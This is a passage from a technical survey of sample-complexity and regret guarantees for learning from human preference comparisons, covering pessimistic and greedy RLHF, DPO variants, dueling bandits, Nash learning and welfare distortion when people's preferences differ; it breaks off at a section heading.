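The greedy policy picks A and loses 1.0 relative to D, the best option. More comparisons of A with B don't change this, so the expected regret stays near 0.27 however large N becomes. The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1 for every N above 1, although the proof covers only N above 500. The bound also holds for smaller N. For these N, the cap on θ can make the estimated first weight negative even though B won, but this happens at most about 2% of the time.

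With 10,000 comparisons, the pessimistic policy picks D in more than 99% of samples and otherwise picks C, which loses 0.1. With only 100 comparisons, the penalty on D is 0.5 and the policy usually picks C. The policy's regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, up to a factor of log(1/δ).

Nobody compared D with another option in this example, but the data still cover it because its only nonzero feature is the one in which A and B differ. The penalties on A and B stay near 5 because the coverage factor for those options grows like √N, which cancels the decrease in f. If the share of comparisons between B and C stayed fixed as N grew, the greedy policy would also choose D. Pessimism therefore matters most when the data cover a good policy but leave some bad ones nearly untested.

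Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to a pattern that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, in which the true reward first rose and then fell as training increased the learned reward.

### No method can do much better

Zhu and colleagues prove that, for large enough N, every method has a regret of at least order Λ√(d/N) on some problem whose coverage factor, with v = 0, is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the upper bound for pessimism, apart from constants and the factor 1/γ.

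The proof uses d/3 prompts with three answers each. The third answer has a known score of zero, and people compare the other two only with it. The first answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently for each prompt, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the prompt's comparisons involve it. With 1,000 comparisons per prompt and Λ = 5, the first answer is in 80 of them, so its score has a standard error of about 0.22. No method can reliably detect an advantage much smaller than that. Assouad's lemma adds up the errors from these two-way tests to give a bound for the whole policy. The scores in the construction span a limited range, so the proof doesn't show that the exponential factor 1/γ is necessary.

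The upper bound extends to other kinds of feedback. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank several answers, then split each ranking into pairs and treated the pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove the same √(d/N) rate for that procedure, although maximising the likelihood of whole rankings is more accurate in large samples.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study tasks of H steps in which people compare only complete attempts. With N comparisons, a pessimistic method has regret of order H²√(C/N), up to factors from the BTL model. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. For a fixed C, doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given regret by 16. Ren and Xie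 prove that no method can improve on this dependence on H and N when the data are numerical ratings of complete attempts.

### When a KL penalty replaces pessimism

The method of Zhu and colleagues is hard to use with a neural reward model. Finding the worst network in a confidence set is impractical, and their error bound for nonlinear scores includes a term that doesn't shrink as N grows. They argue that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect to pessimism, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Later results make this argument precise and obtain faster rates, but they measure regret differently.

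Suppose training maximises the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref. (Many papers write η for 1/τ.) The best policy then gives each answer x, with score s(x), a probability proportional to π_ref(x)e^(s(x)/τ). *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the MLE scores in this formula, with no penalty for uncertainty, achieves a regret of ε with order 1/ε comparisons. Pessimism without a KL penalty needs order 1/ε².

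The rate is faster because the regularised objective is flat near its maximum. If a policy is optimal for the wrong scores, its regret is exactly τ times its KL divergence from the policy that is optimal for the true scores. With two answers, a reference policy that picks each half the time, τ = 1 and a true score gap of 0.1, the best policy picks the better answer 52.5% of the time. If the estimated gap is −0.1, the learned policy picks it 47.5% of the time and the regret is 0.005. If the estimated gap is 0, the error is half as large and the regret is a quarter as large, 0.00125. Squared errors in the scores shrink like 1/N, so the regret does too.

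This regret is relative to the best policy under the penalty. In the example, that policy still gives the worse answer 47.5% of the time, and the regret doesn't include the score lost as a result.

The formula also explains why the greedy estimate is safe. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each answer's probability stays within a factor of e^(1/τ) of its reference probability. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy the method could produce. The four-option example lacks this coverage because C's share of the comparisons tends to zero and people never compared D.

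Coverage of the reference policy thus replaces pessimism, but many more comparisons are needed when the KL penalty τ is weak. Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires (6/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) × C log(M/δ)/ε comparisons, where M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and C measures how much rarer a pair of answers is in the data than under the reference policy. The factor (6/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) is about 121 at τ = 1 and about 79 billion at τ = 0.1.

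Keeping pessimism can relax the coverage requirement without losing the faster rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, use noisy ratings instead of comparisons and swap the two arguments of the KL divergence, which mainly discourages a policy from abandoning answers that the reference policy gives. In the simplest version, their method subtracts from each answer's mean rating an amount proportional to one over the square root of its number of ratings, and treats answers without ratings as worth zero. The data need to cover only the best policy, and the method needs on the order of 1/(τε) ratings. This is smaller than the usual 1/ε² only if τ is larger than ε, and they also prove that 1/ε² returns when the penalty is weak.

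### Games between policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) doesn't fit scores. Two policies each produce an answer, the payoff is the win rate, and training looks for an equilibrium in which neither policy can gain by changing. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, fit the payoffs by least squares and solve the fitted game with a KL penalty on both policies and no pessimism. They show that the duality gap, the total amount the two policies could gain by switching to their best responses, is at most of order (1/τ + 1/τ³)C log(M/δ)/N, where M is now the number of candidate payoff functions. Earlier pessimistic methods had a guarantee of order 1/√N.

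Unilateral coverage replaces pessimism here, and the C in this bound measures it. The data must cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent, not only with itself. The proof relies on the game being zero-sum. Errors in the payoffs shift both players' policies, but one player's gain from an error is the other's loss, so the errors at pairs where both players depart from the equilibrium cancel. Only the errors that unilateral coverage controls remain. This cancellation also avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ.

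Nobody can check unilateral coverage directly, because the equilibrium is unknown before training. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead requires the data to cover every case in which one player departs from its known reference policy while the others follow theirs. Its method allows m players with different aims, learns from noisy ratings, and keeps the 1/N rate for Nash equilibria, but the bound contains a factor of e^(m/τ).

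### When the best answer has a clear lead

These rates describe how quickly a whole distribution over answers approaches its target. A system that gives only its top-scoring answer just needs to rank the right answer first, even if the scores themselves are quite wrong. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that the expected regret of this greedy choice, measured without a KL penalty, can shrink exponentially in N.

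The earlier two-option example, with β = 5 and a utility gap of 0.08, shows why. Going from 100 to 400 comparisons cuts the chance of picking the worse option from about 2% to less than 0.01%. For a fixed gap, an error requires the share of comparisons won by the better option to fall below its expected value by at least a fixed amount, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

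Kang's theorem requires the pairs of answers to come from the reference policy, and it covers only answers that this policy can produce. It also assumes that under every candidate reward function, not only the true one, the best answer to each prompt leads all others by at least a fixed margin. This assumption excludes the hard cases of worst-case analysis. In the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, the gap between the two best answers shrinks like 1/√N, so no fixed margin holds for every sample size N.

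The regret bound's exponential decay can also be slow. The bound falls like e^(−cN), and for pairs of answers with scores between −1 and 1, c is about g²/928. Any candidate reward function that picks a substantially worse answer fits the comparisons less well, on average, than the true reward function does, and g is the smallest such gap. If g is 0.01, it takes about 9 million comparisons to reduce the bound by a factor of e.

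In a simulation with six answers, five-dimensional prompts and up to 1,000 comparisons, regret fell much faster than this. An exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the average regret, compared with 65.6% for a curve proportional to 1/N. Kang selected a problem in which the best answer led by at least 0.27 on every prompt. But the candidate reward functions included one that scores all answers equally, so the simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's margin assumption.

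### Robust direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy π on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that an answer's score is τ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. It then adjusts π to maximize the probability of the observed comparisons. Like the MLE, DPO can give too much probability to an answer that won a few comparisons by chance.

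In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) add pessimism to DPO. They assume that each answer's true score lies within k(x) of its estimate, s(x), and choose the policy that does best under the worst scores in these intervals. For every policy, the worst case is that all scores are at their lower ends, s(x) − k(x). The robust policy can therefore be computed without retraining, by multiplying each of the DPO policy's probabilities by e^(−k(x)/τ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

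The comparison counts determine the radii through the graph Laplacian L from the previous section. For each prompt, the radius k(x) of answer x is a constant times the square root of x's diagonal entry in L⁺. Suppose people compare answer A with B 100 times and B with C 4 times. If the answers are evenly matched, radii of two standard errors are 0.72 for A, 0.68 for B and 1.34 for C. With τ = 1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of C against A by 0.54. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 0.002, so C gets almost no probability unless its estimated score is well above A's.

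If the true scores are bounded and the comparisons for each prompt connect all its answers, the intervals contain those scores with high probability. The three-step argument for pessimistic MLE then applies here. The regret under the KL penalty is at most twice the average interval radius over the answers that the best regularised policy gives, so the data need to cover those answers well. Connectedness is hard to achieve for language models because they can give an enormous number of answers to each prompt and people compare only a few.

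The experiments are small. Ahmed and colleagues used a grid world with safe and risky actions, where some actions had far fewer comparisons than others, and doubled the randomness of the environment at test time. Robust DPO had an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and 73% fewer constraint violations. They also reweighted the outputs of a language model with half a billion parameters, replacing the Laplacian radii with a score for how ambiguous each comparison was. The model's accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at 58%, and only the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers grew, from 22.0 to 23.1.

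## What regret can a learner guarantee when it picks the comparisons?

When a system can collect more comparisons, overestimating an option does less harm, because showing it again yields answers that correct the estimate. Underestimating a good option is more dangerous, because the system may never show it again.

In a dueling bandit, a learner shows a person two options in each of T rounds and sees only which one wins. Yue and Joachims framed search engine tuning as a dueling bandit in 2009. The learner's cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds of V(π*) − V(π_t), where π_t is its policy in round t. If this sum grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching an average of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Most of the guarantees below count regret only for the option drawn from π_t. The other option, called the opponent, often comes from a fixed policy.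 If people receive both options, the opponent's losses add an amount proportional to T.

### Optimism

Suppose β = 5 and options A, B and C have utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. C loses its first comparison with A 11.9% of the time. A learner that drops C after that loss and shows only A and B gets no more data on C, so it can't correct the mistake and loses at least 0.3 in every later round. Its expected regret grows by at least 0.036 per round.

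An optimistic learner values each policy under the most favourable parameter in the confidence set and picks the policy with the highest value. After C loses once, it could still be much better than A, so the learner shows it again. The learner gains welfare if C is good, and if C is bad, the new answers narrow the confidence set and the learner drops C. A pessimistic learner would drop C immediately, which makes sense with fixed data because no later answer can correct a bad choice.

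The standard proof bounds the regret in each round by the width of the confidence set. Suppose scores are θ·φ(x), as in the previous section, and the opponent comes from a fixed policy. Let X_t be the average features of π_t minus those of the opponent. The learner picks the policy π_t and the plausible weights θ_t that together give the largest lead over the opponent, θ_t·X_t. If the confidence set contains the true weights θ*, this lead is at least the true lead of the best policy. The regret in round t is therefore at most

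θ_t·X_t − θ*·X_t = (θ_t − θ*)·X_t.

The regret in round t is at most the width of the confidence set in the direction X_t. The comparison in that round tests the same direction, so the learner can incur large regret only in a round where it also has a lot to learn.

The widths sum to order √T. With K separate options, the width for an option after n comparisons is about c/√n for some constant c. These widths sum to at most 2c√N over N comparisons, so K options that share T rounds contribute at most 2c√(KT). With features, let G_t be the identity matrix plus the sum of X_sX_sᵀ over earlier rounds. The width is at most 2b√(X_tᵀG_t⁻¹X_t), where b is the radius of the confidence set. Each round multiplies the determinant of G_t by 1 + X_tᵀG_t⁻¹X_t. If no X_t is longer than 1, the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d and each X_tᵀG_t⁻¹X_t is at most 1, so these terms sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/d).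 The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the widths by order b√(dT), up to logarithms. Since b grows like √d, the regret is of order d√T.

No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T in the worst case. Suppose two options differ in score by 1/√T. Even after T comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is 2/√T, so the best test is wrong about 31% of the time, and more often in earlier rounds. The regret is therefore at least about 0.31√T for one of the two possible orderings.

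A learner can also explore by drawing a plausible parameter at random and acting as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a regret bound of order √T for this method.

### Why a weak opponent teaches little

The radius b contains the factor 1/γ from the previous section, and this factor grows exponentially with κ, the range of the scores. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the factor to the step that converts errors in win probabilities into errors in scores. That step divides by the slope of σ, which is tiny when one answer almost always wins.

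Suppose β = 10 and answers A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. Against C, A wins 99.995% of comparisons and B wins 99.966%. B loses to C about once in 3,000 comparisons, so thousands of comparisons with C may reveal no difference between A and B. If people compare A with B directly, A wins 88.1% of the time.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this is a real failure, not only a loose bound. In its version of the example, the opponent always comes from a reference policy that almost always gives C. If A and B are rare enough under that policy, then with probability at least 1/64 an optimistic learner's regret stays above 0.01 per round for up to e^κ/2 rounds, or about 11,000 at κ = 10. The existing algorithms XPO and SELM choose opponents this way.

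Drawing both answers from the current policy can fail too. In another of Li and Yan's examples, A scores 1, B and C score 0, and the learner measures uncertainty relative to a fixed policy that favours A. Until people compare B or C with A, the learner can't rule out that either scores far above A. The optimistic policy therefore gives B and C nearly all its probability, and people compare those two with each other, which provides no information about A. With probability at least 16%, the learner loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round e^(κ/τ)/2, where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. That is again about 11,000 rounds at κ = 1 and τ = 0.1.

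Li and Yan's own method compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the latest policy. With K options, no prompts and no KL penalty, its regret is of order (K^1.5 κ^1.5 + K²κ)√T, up to logarithmic factors.

### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues had already removed the exponential factor with SE-POPO, an algorithm that also works with prompts. The XPO paper had conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable.

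SE-POPO is optimistic about win rates instead of scores. In each round, it looks for scores that fit the comparisons well and also predict a high win rate for its policy against the current opponent. The proof above then applies to win rates directly, with no division by the slope of σ. Over T rounds, the policies' total shortfall in win rate, relative to the best policy, is of order √(dT) up to logarithms, whatever the range of the scores. (The weight on the predicted win rate must be of order √(T/d). The theorem gives the reciprocal, with which the bound in the proof would grow like T^1.5.)

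A policy can still fall far short in score when its shortfall in win rate is small, as when A and B both face C. SE-POPO therefore replaces the opponent every T rounds. The first opponent is the reference policy, and each later one is the policy learned in the previous interval. The algorithm runs for κ intervals, rounded up.

If the learned policy's answer to a prompt scores more than 1 above the opponent's, the next opponent's score on that prompt is more than 1 higher than the current opponent's. Since the scores span only κ, this can happen at most about κ times for each prompt. Otherwise, the policy's answer beats the opponent's at most 73.1% of the time, where σ is still steep. Chen and colleagues prove that the answer's shortfall in score is then at most 20κ times its shortfall in win rate.

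In total, SE-POPO needs on the order of dκ⁷ log(M/δ)/ε² comparisons to find a policy with a regret of ε in score, where M is the number of candidate reward functions. For a regret of ε in utility, with κ = β, the factor κ⁷ becomes β⁵. A regret bound proportional to e^κ√T would require e^(2κ)/ε² comparisons. Ignoring constants, κ⁷ is smaller than e^(2κ) once κ exceeds about 6.6. At κ = 10, κ⁷ is 10 million and e^(2κ) is about 485 million.

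The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features. If scores in the BTL model are linear in some features, the win probabilities generally are not, so d may have to be much larger than the number of those features.

Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using another model's judgements in place of people's. After three iterations, this version's win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO without optimism. They also found that DPO's win rate against the initial model was 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. That difference fits the theory, but three iterations are too few to show how the need for data grows with κ.

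### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

If the objective includes a KL penalty, the learner can do without optimism. In the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The learner then refits the MLE and uses the estimated scores in the formula for the best policy under the penalty. With scores between 0 and 1, the regret under the penalised objective is at most

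(4/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) × d log(MT/δ).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how much new pairs can still separate candidate reward functions that nearly agree on all earlier pairs. For linear scores, it is of order log T times the number of features. The factor (4/τ)e^(2/τ + 1) is about 80 at τ = 1 and 53 billion at τ = 0.1. (The proof omits a square when it converts win probabilities into scores. Correcting this multiplies both numbers by about 5.)

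The penalty replaces exploration because it keeps every answer's probability within a factor of e^(1/τ) of its reference probability, as it does with fixed data, so the learner never abandons an answer. At τ = 1, an answer with a reference probability of 10% keeps a probability of at least 3.7%, however badly it did in early comparisons. At τ = 0.1, this minimum falls to about one in 220,000, which is why the constant is so large.

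The regret per round again shrinks with the squared error in the scores, like 1/t, so the total over T rounds grows like log T. In the earlier example with a score gap of 1/√T, mistaking which option is better adds regret on the order of 1/(τT) per round, so the total no longer grows with T.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension with a short proof. The regret in round t is at most 1/τ times the current estimate's expected squared error under a policy between the current one and the best one. The estimate's expected squared errors under the policies of all earlier rounds sum to at most order log(MT/δ). Any two policies the learner could use give each answer probabilities within a factor of e^(2/τ) of each other, so the expected squared error that bounds the regret in round t is at most e^(2/τ) times the average under the policies of the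 past t − 1 rounds. Summing over rounds gives a regret bound of order (1/τ)e^(2/τ) log T log(MT/δ).

Wang and colleagues also show that optimism has regret of order min(d/τ, √(dT)), up to logarithmic factors and without the exponential factor in 1/τ. With d = 1,000 and a million rounds, the greedy bound is smaller only when τ is above about 0.47, ignoring constants. Developers typically use a much weaker penalty, with τ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the theorem can't explain why greedy methods work for them.

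Simulation results are only partly consistent. Wu and colleagues found that optimism had slightly lower regret at τ = 1. In simulations with numerical ratings, three prompts and three answers, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling did better under strong and moderate penalties, while optimism did better when the penalty was close to zero.

These theorems fix the range of the scores at 1. With a range of κ, the ratio between policies can reach e^(2κ/τ), and the slope of σ adds another exponential factor. Li and Yan avoid both factors, but their regret bound grows faster with T, as T^((τ + 1)/(τ + 2)), which is about T^0.52 at τ = 0.1. They conjecture that learners can't avoid this trade-off.

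*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also proves logarithmic regret for optimistic learners with numerical ratings and other divergences in place of KL, so KL is not essential. Kang shows that, under the fixed-margin assumption from the previous section, always choosing the top-scoring answer keeps cumulative regret bounded for all T rather than growing logarithmically, because the losses shrink exponentially and so have a finite sum.

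### How sampling from the current policy improves coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO in batches. For each batch, people compare pairs of answers from the current policy, and DPO refits the policy to that batch alone. Scores are linear in known features, and R is the maximum length of the weights after division by τ.

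Coverage improves as the policy improves. Let C(r) be the worst coverage factor among policies whose weights are within r of the target's. After a batch of n comparisons, the squared error in the weights is at most of order C(r)/n. The next batch comes from a policy closer to the target, so C(r) is smaller and the same number of comparisons reduces the error further.

If n is at least of order C(R), the error shrinks by a constant factor per batch until it reaches order R/√n. Reaching an error of ε then takes about R²/ε² + C(R) log(R/ε) comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that methods that sample only from the initial policy need on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case. With R = 5, C(R) = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives about 256,000 comparisons and the second gives 10 million, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the number of features.

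The first batch must still contain on the order of C(R) comparisons, where R is roughly κ/τ and C(R) can grow exponentially with R. If the learner draws half of the comparisons from a fixed design that tests every feature direction, this requirement disappears and two batches of order dR²/ε² are enough. However, the learner then has to compute the design for every prompt and show answers that the initial policy might almost never give.

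### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants and most logarithms. Regret under a KL penalty is measured against the best penalised policy, so a logarithmic rate with the penalty doesn't imply higher welfare than a √T rate without it.

| Method | Objective | Main assumption | Rate | Dependence on score range κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about scores | Average score | Scores linear in d features | Regret d√T | Exponential |
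| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | Average score | Win probabilities linear in d features | d/ε² comparisons | κ⁷ |
| Successive policies, Li and Yan | Average score | Finite set of options, no prompts | Regret √T | Polynomial |
| Successive policies, Li and Yan | Score minus KL penalty | Same, and a reference policy that roughly agrees with people | Regret T^((τ + 1)/(τ + 2)) | Polynomial |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | Score minus KL penalty | Eluder dimension d | Regret d log T | Exponential in κ/τ |
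| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | Score minus KL penalty | Finite set of candidate reward functions | Regret (log T)² | Exponential in κ/τ |
| Optimism, Wang and colleagues | Score minus KL penalty | Eluder dimension d | Regret min(d/τ, √(dT)) | Exponential in κ, but not in 1/τ |
| DPO in batches, Kim and colleagues | Distance to the best penalised policy | Scores linear in features, large first batch | R²/ε² + C(R) log(R/ε) comparisons | C(R) can be exponential in κ/τ |

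## How much welfare can be lost when people differ, even with unlimited data?

The rates in the last three sections apply when everyone shares one set of utilities, so enough well-chosen comparisons identify the best option. When people differ, some welfare can be lost however many comparisons they make. Gölz and colleagues calculated how much. In their basic setting, the system draws people at random and each person makes one comparison. With many options, the highest average utility any method can guarantee is a fraction of the highest achievable. That fraction depends only on β and is about 92% at β = 1 and 39% at β = 5.

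### What the answers reveal

Each answer comes from a new person, so unlimited data on m options give only m(m − 1)/2 win rates, where p(x, y) is the win rate of x over y. Because σ is curved, these win rates don't determine average utilities, as the earlier example with a 60% win rate showed.

Other kinds of answers can reveal average utilities. Gölz and colleagues recall a case that Caragiannis and Procaccia analysed in 2011, in which each person's utilities sum to 1 and the person votes for one option, choosing each with probability equal to its utility. An option's expected share of the vote then equals its average utility, so with enough voters the option with the most votes is the best. The lower bound, in contrast, depends on the BTL curve not being a straight line.

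### A population in which every comparison is a coin flip

A minority values one of the m options, a, at 1 and every other option at 0. The majority values a at 0 and every other option at a small number h. Everyone is indifferent among the options other than a, so when two of those are compared, each is equally likely to be chosen.

When people compare a with another option, a member of the minority picks a with probability 1/2 + s, where s = σ(β) − 1/2. A member of the majority picks a with probability 1/2 − t, where t = σ(βh) − 1/2. If the minority makes up a share θ = t/(s + t) of the population, then θs = (1 − θ)t and the two effects cancel. The option a then also wins exactly half of its comparisons. (The appendix by Gölz and colleagues prints the minority's share for both groups. The majority's share is s/(s + t).)

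With β = 5 and h = 0.1, the minority is 19.9% of the population. Its members pick a in 99.3% of comparisons and the majority picks a in 37.8%, so the population average is 50%. The average utility of a is 0.199. The average utility of every other option is 0.801 × 0.1, or 0.080, so a has 2.48 times the average utility of any other option.

No method can reliably find a. There are m versions of this population, one for each option that could be a, and in every version all the answers are fair coin flips. A method's probability of picking any given option is therefore the same in every version. These probabilities sum to 1 across the m options, so at least one option has probability at most 1/m of being picked. In the version where that option is a, the method picks a different option with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

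To put numbers on this, let r = hs/t, the average utility of the other options as a fraction of a's. In that version, the method gets at most r + (1 − r)/m of the best average utility. As h falls towards zero, t/h approaches β/4, the slope of σ(βh) at h = 0, and r approaches s/(β/4). With many options, no method can therefore guarantee a distortion below

(β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

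At β = 5, this distortion factor is 2.53. With fewer options, the construction gives a weaker bound.

| Number of options | Lower bound on distortion at β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.50 |
| No limit | 2.53 |

Gölz and colleagues state the result for samples that grow without limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives a version that holds at every sample size, even if the system chooses each pair after seeing all the earlier answers. Choosing pairs this way doesn't help because the next answer is equally likely to favor either option, whichever pair the system picks. Statisticians had already shown that comparisons can fail to identify a mixture of ranking models. The construction also shows how much welfare can be lost as a result.

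### Bounding the curve with straight lines

A method that achieves the same factor exists, and the proof rests on one inequality, which Gölz and colleagues call the linearization lemma. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − sv.

At β = 5, the right-hand side is 1.25u − 0.493v.

The proof bounds the curve σ(βd) between two straight lines for gaps d from 0 to 1. The curve is concave on this range, so it lies below its tangent at d = 0, which has slope β/4, and above the chord joining its points at d = 0 and d = 1, which has slope s. Therefore β/4 is larger than s.

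If u is at least v, the tangent shows that the left-hand side is at most (β/4)u − (β/4)v. Replacing the second β/4 with the smaller number s can only increase this bound, and it gives the right-hand side of the lemma. If u is less than v, the chord and the symmetry of σ show that the left-hand side is at most su − sv. Replacing the first s with the larger number β/4 can only increase this bound, and it again gives the right-hand side.

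The lemma can be very loose. For someone who values both options at 0.5, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.378 at β = 5. But the lemma is exact for someone with u = 0 and v = 1, and almost exact for someone with a small u and v = 0. If u is the utility of an ordinary option and v is the utility of option a, the first person belongs to the minority in the lower bound and the second to the majority, which is why the two bounds match.

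The right-hand side is linear in u and v, so averaging over the population replaces them with average utilities. Writing W(x) for the average utility of x,

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)W(x) − sW(y).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is at least zero, so the average utility of y is at most (β/4)/s times that of x. This is the same factor as in the lower bound.

### A lottery that never loses on average

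An option that beats every other option in a majority of comparisons, called a Condorcet winner, would therefore achieve the distortion factor. Such an option may not exist, even if every individual is consistent. For example, if A beats B in 55% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 65%, then any option the system picks loses to another in a majority of comparisons.

A random choice avoids this problem. If the system picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6, its choice wins half of its comparisons with each of the three options. Against A, for example, picking B lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points half of the time and picking C raises it by 15 points a sixth of the time, so the two effects cancel. This random choice is the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing the idea and Fishburn with developing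 it systematically.

A maximal lottery always exists. Suppose two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and each player's payoff is their option's win rate against the other's, minus the other's win rate against theirs. This game is zero-sum and symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least zero. That strategy is a lottery π that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any option. A linear program can find π from the win rates without knowing β. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it.

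The upper bound now takes a single application of the lemma. Let x* be the option with the highest average utility. Averaging the lemma over options x drawn from π gives

0 ≤ (average of p(x, x*)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)W(π) − sW(x*),

and so W(x*)/W(π) is at most (β/4)/s. The proof needs only that the lottery holds its own against x*. The system doesn't know which option that is, but a maximal lottery holds its own against all of them. The bound is the same for any number of options, whereas with noiseless rankings the distortion of every rule grows at least like √m in the worst case, even if each person's utilities sum to 1.

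NLHF reduces to the maximal lottery when nothing ties the policy to a reference model. RLHF and several familiar voting rules have weaker guarantees.

### The size of the loss

The next table gives the distortion factor and the share of the best average utility that it guarantees. The last column gives the largest possible regret, in the limit of many options.

| β | Distortion factor | Guaranteed share of the best average utility | Largest regret |
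|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% | 0.32 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest judging which row is realistic by how often people pick the worst possible option over the best possible one. If this happens 1% of the time, then β = ln 99, or about 4.6, and the factor is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call this a reasonable worst-case guarantee, though it still allows a system to lose up to 57% of the achievable welfare with unlimited data.

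Different populations produce the largest ratio and the largest regret. The ratio approaches 2.53 only as h approaches zero, when there is little welfare to lose. With β = 5 and h = 0.01, the average utility is 0.025 for a and 0.010 for the other options, so choosing one of them instead of a loses only 0.015. The regret is largest, at 0.212, near h = 0.35. There the minority is 42% of the population and the average utility is 0.416 for a and 0.204 for the others, a ratio of only 2.04.

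The maximal lottery also has the best possible worst-case regret when there are many options. To see why, we can plot the probability of picking x* over the lottery's choice against the utility gap d between the two. At β = 5, the line that meets this curve at d = 1 and touches it near d = −0.35 never rises above the curve between −1 and 1. So x*'s win rate is at least the line's height at the average gap. The line reaches 1/2 at d = 0.212, and x* wins at most half of its comparisons with the maximal lottery, so the average gap can't exceed 0.212.

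The loss is smaller when people nearly agree on a favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proves this by applying the lemma to how far each option falls short of a person's favourite. Let G be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite, minus the average utility of the best single option. The regret of the maximal lottery is at most G × (distortion factor − 1). Suppose β = 5, personal favourites would give people 0.60 on average, and the best single option gives 0.55. The maximal lottery then yields at least 0.55 − 1.53 × 0.05, or about 0.47, while the distortion factor alone guarantees only 0.22. If everyone has the same favourite, the maximal lottery loses nothing, even if people disagree about all the other options.

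### What a finite sample adds

With finite data, the system computes the maximal lottery from estimated win rates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the lottery wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with x*, and the same proof gives

W(π) ≥ W(x*)/(distortion factor) − 4ε/β.

Gölz and colleagues bound ε for n people who each compare one pair, where the system draws both options independently and picks each option with probability at least μ. The expected average utility is then below W(x*)/(distortion factor) by at most order

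(1/β)√(log(mn)/(nμ²)) + log(mn)/(nβμ²).

If all options are equally likely to appear, μ is 1/m, and the number of comparisons must grow roughly like m² because each of about m²/2 win rates needs its own estimate.

For example, with four options and 10,000 comparisons of each of the six pairs, all six estimates are within 0.017 of the truth with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. At β = 5, this sampling error reduces average utility by at most 0.013. If the best option has an average utility of 0.5, the guaranteed average utility falls from 0.197 with unlimited data to 0.184, so nearly all of the possible loss comes from differences between people.

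A system that chooses its pairs during learning needs fewer comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives an algorithm that compares an option from the current policy with a random alternative. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to m − 1, apart from logarithmic factors, because it concentrates on pairs that include an option the policy is likely to choose. With uniformly random pairs, the same algorithm needs a number proportional to m(m − 1)/2. With 100 options, a million comparisons and β = 5, the error term at 95% confidence is about 0.11 for the adaptive version and 0.89 for random pairs, which is too large to give any guarantee. The distortion factor is the same in both cases.

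### Why noisier answers reveal more

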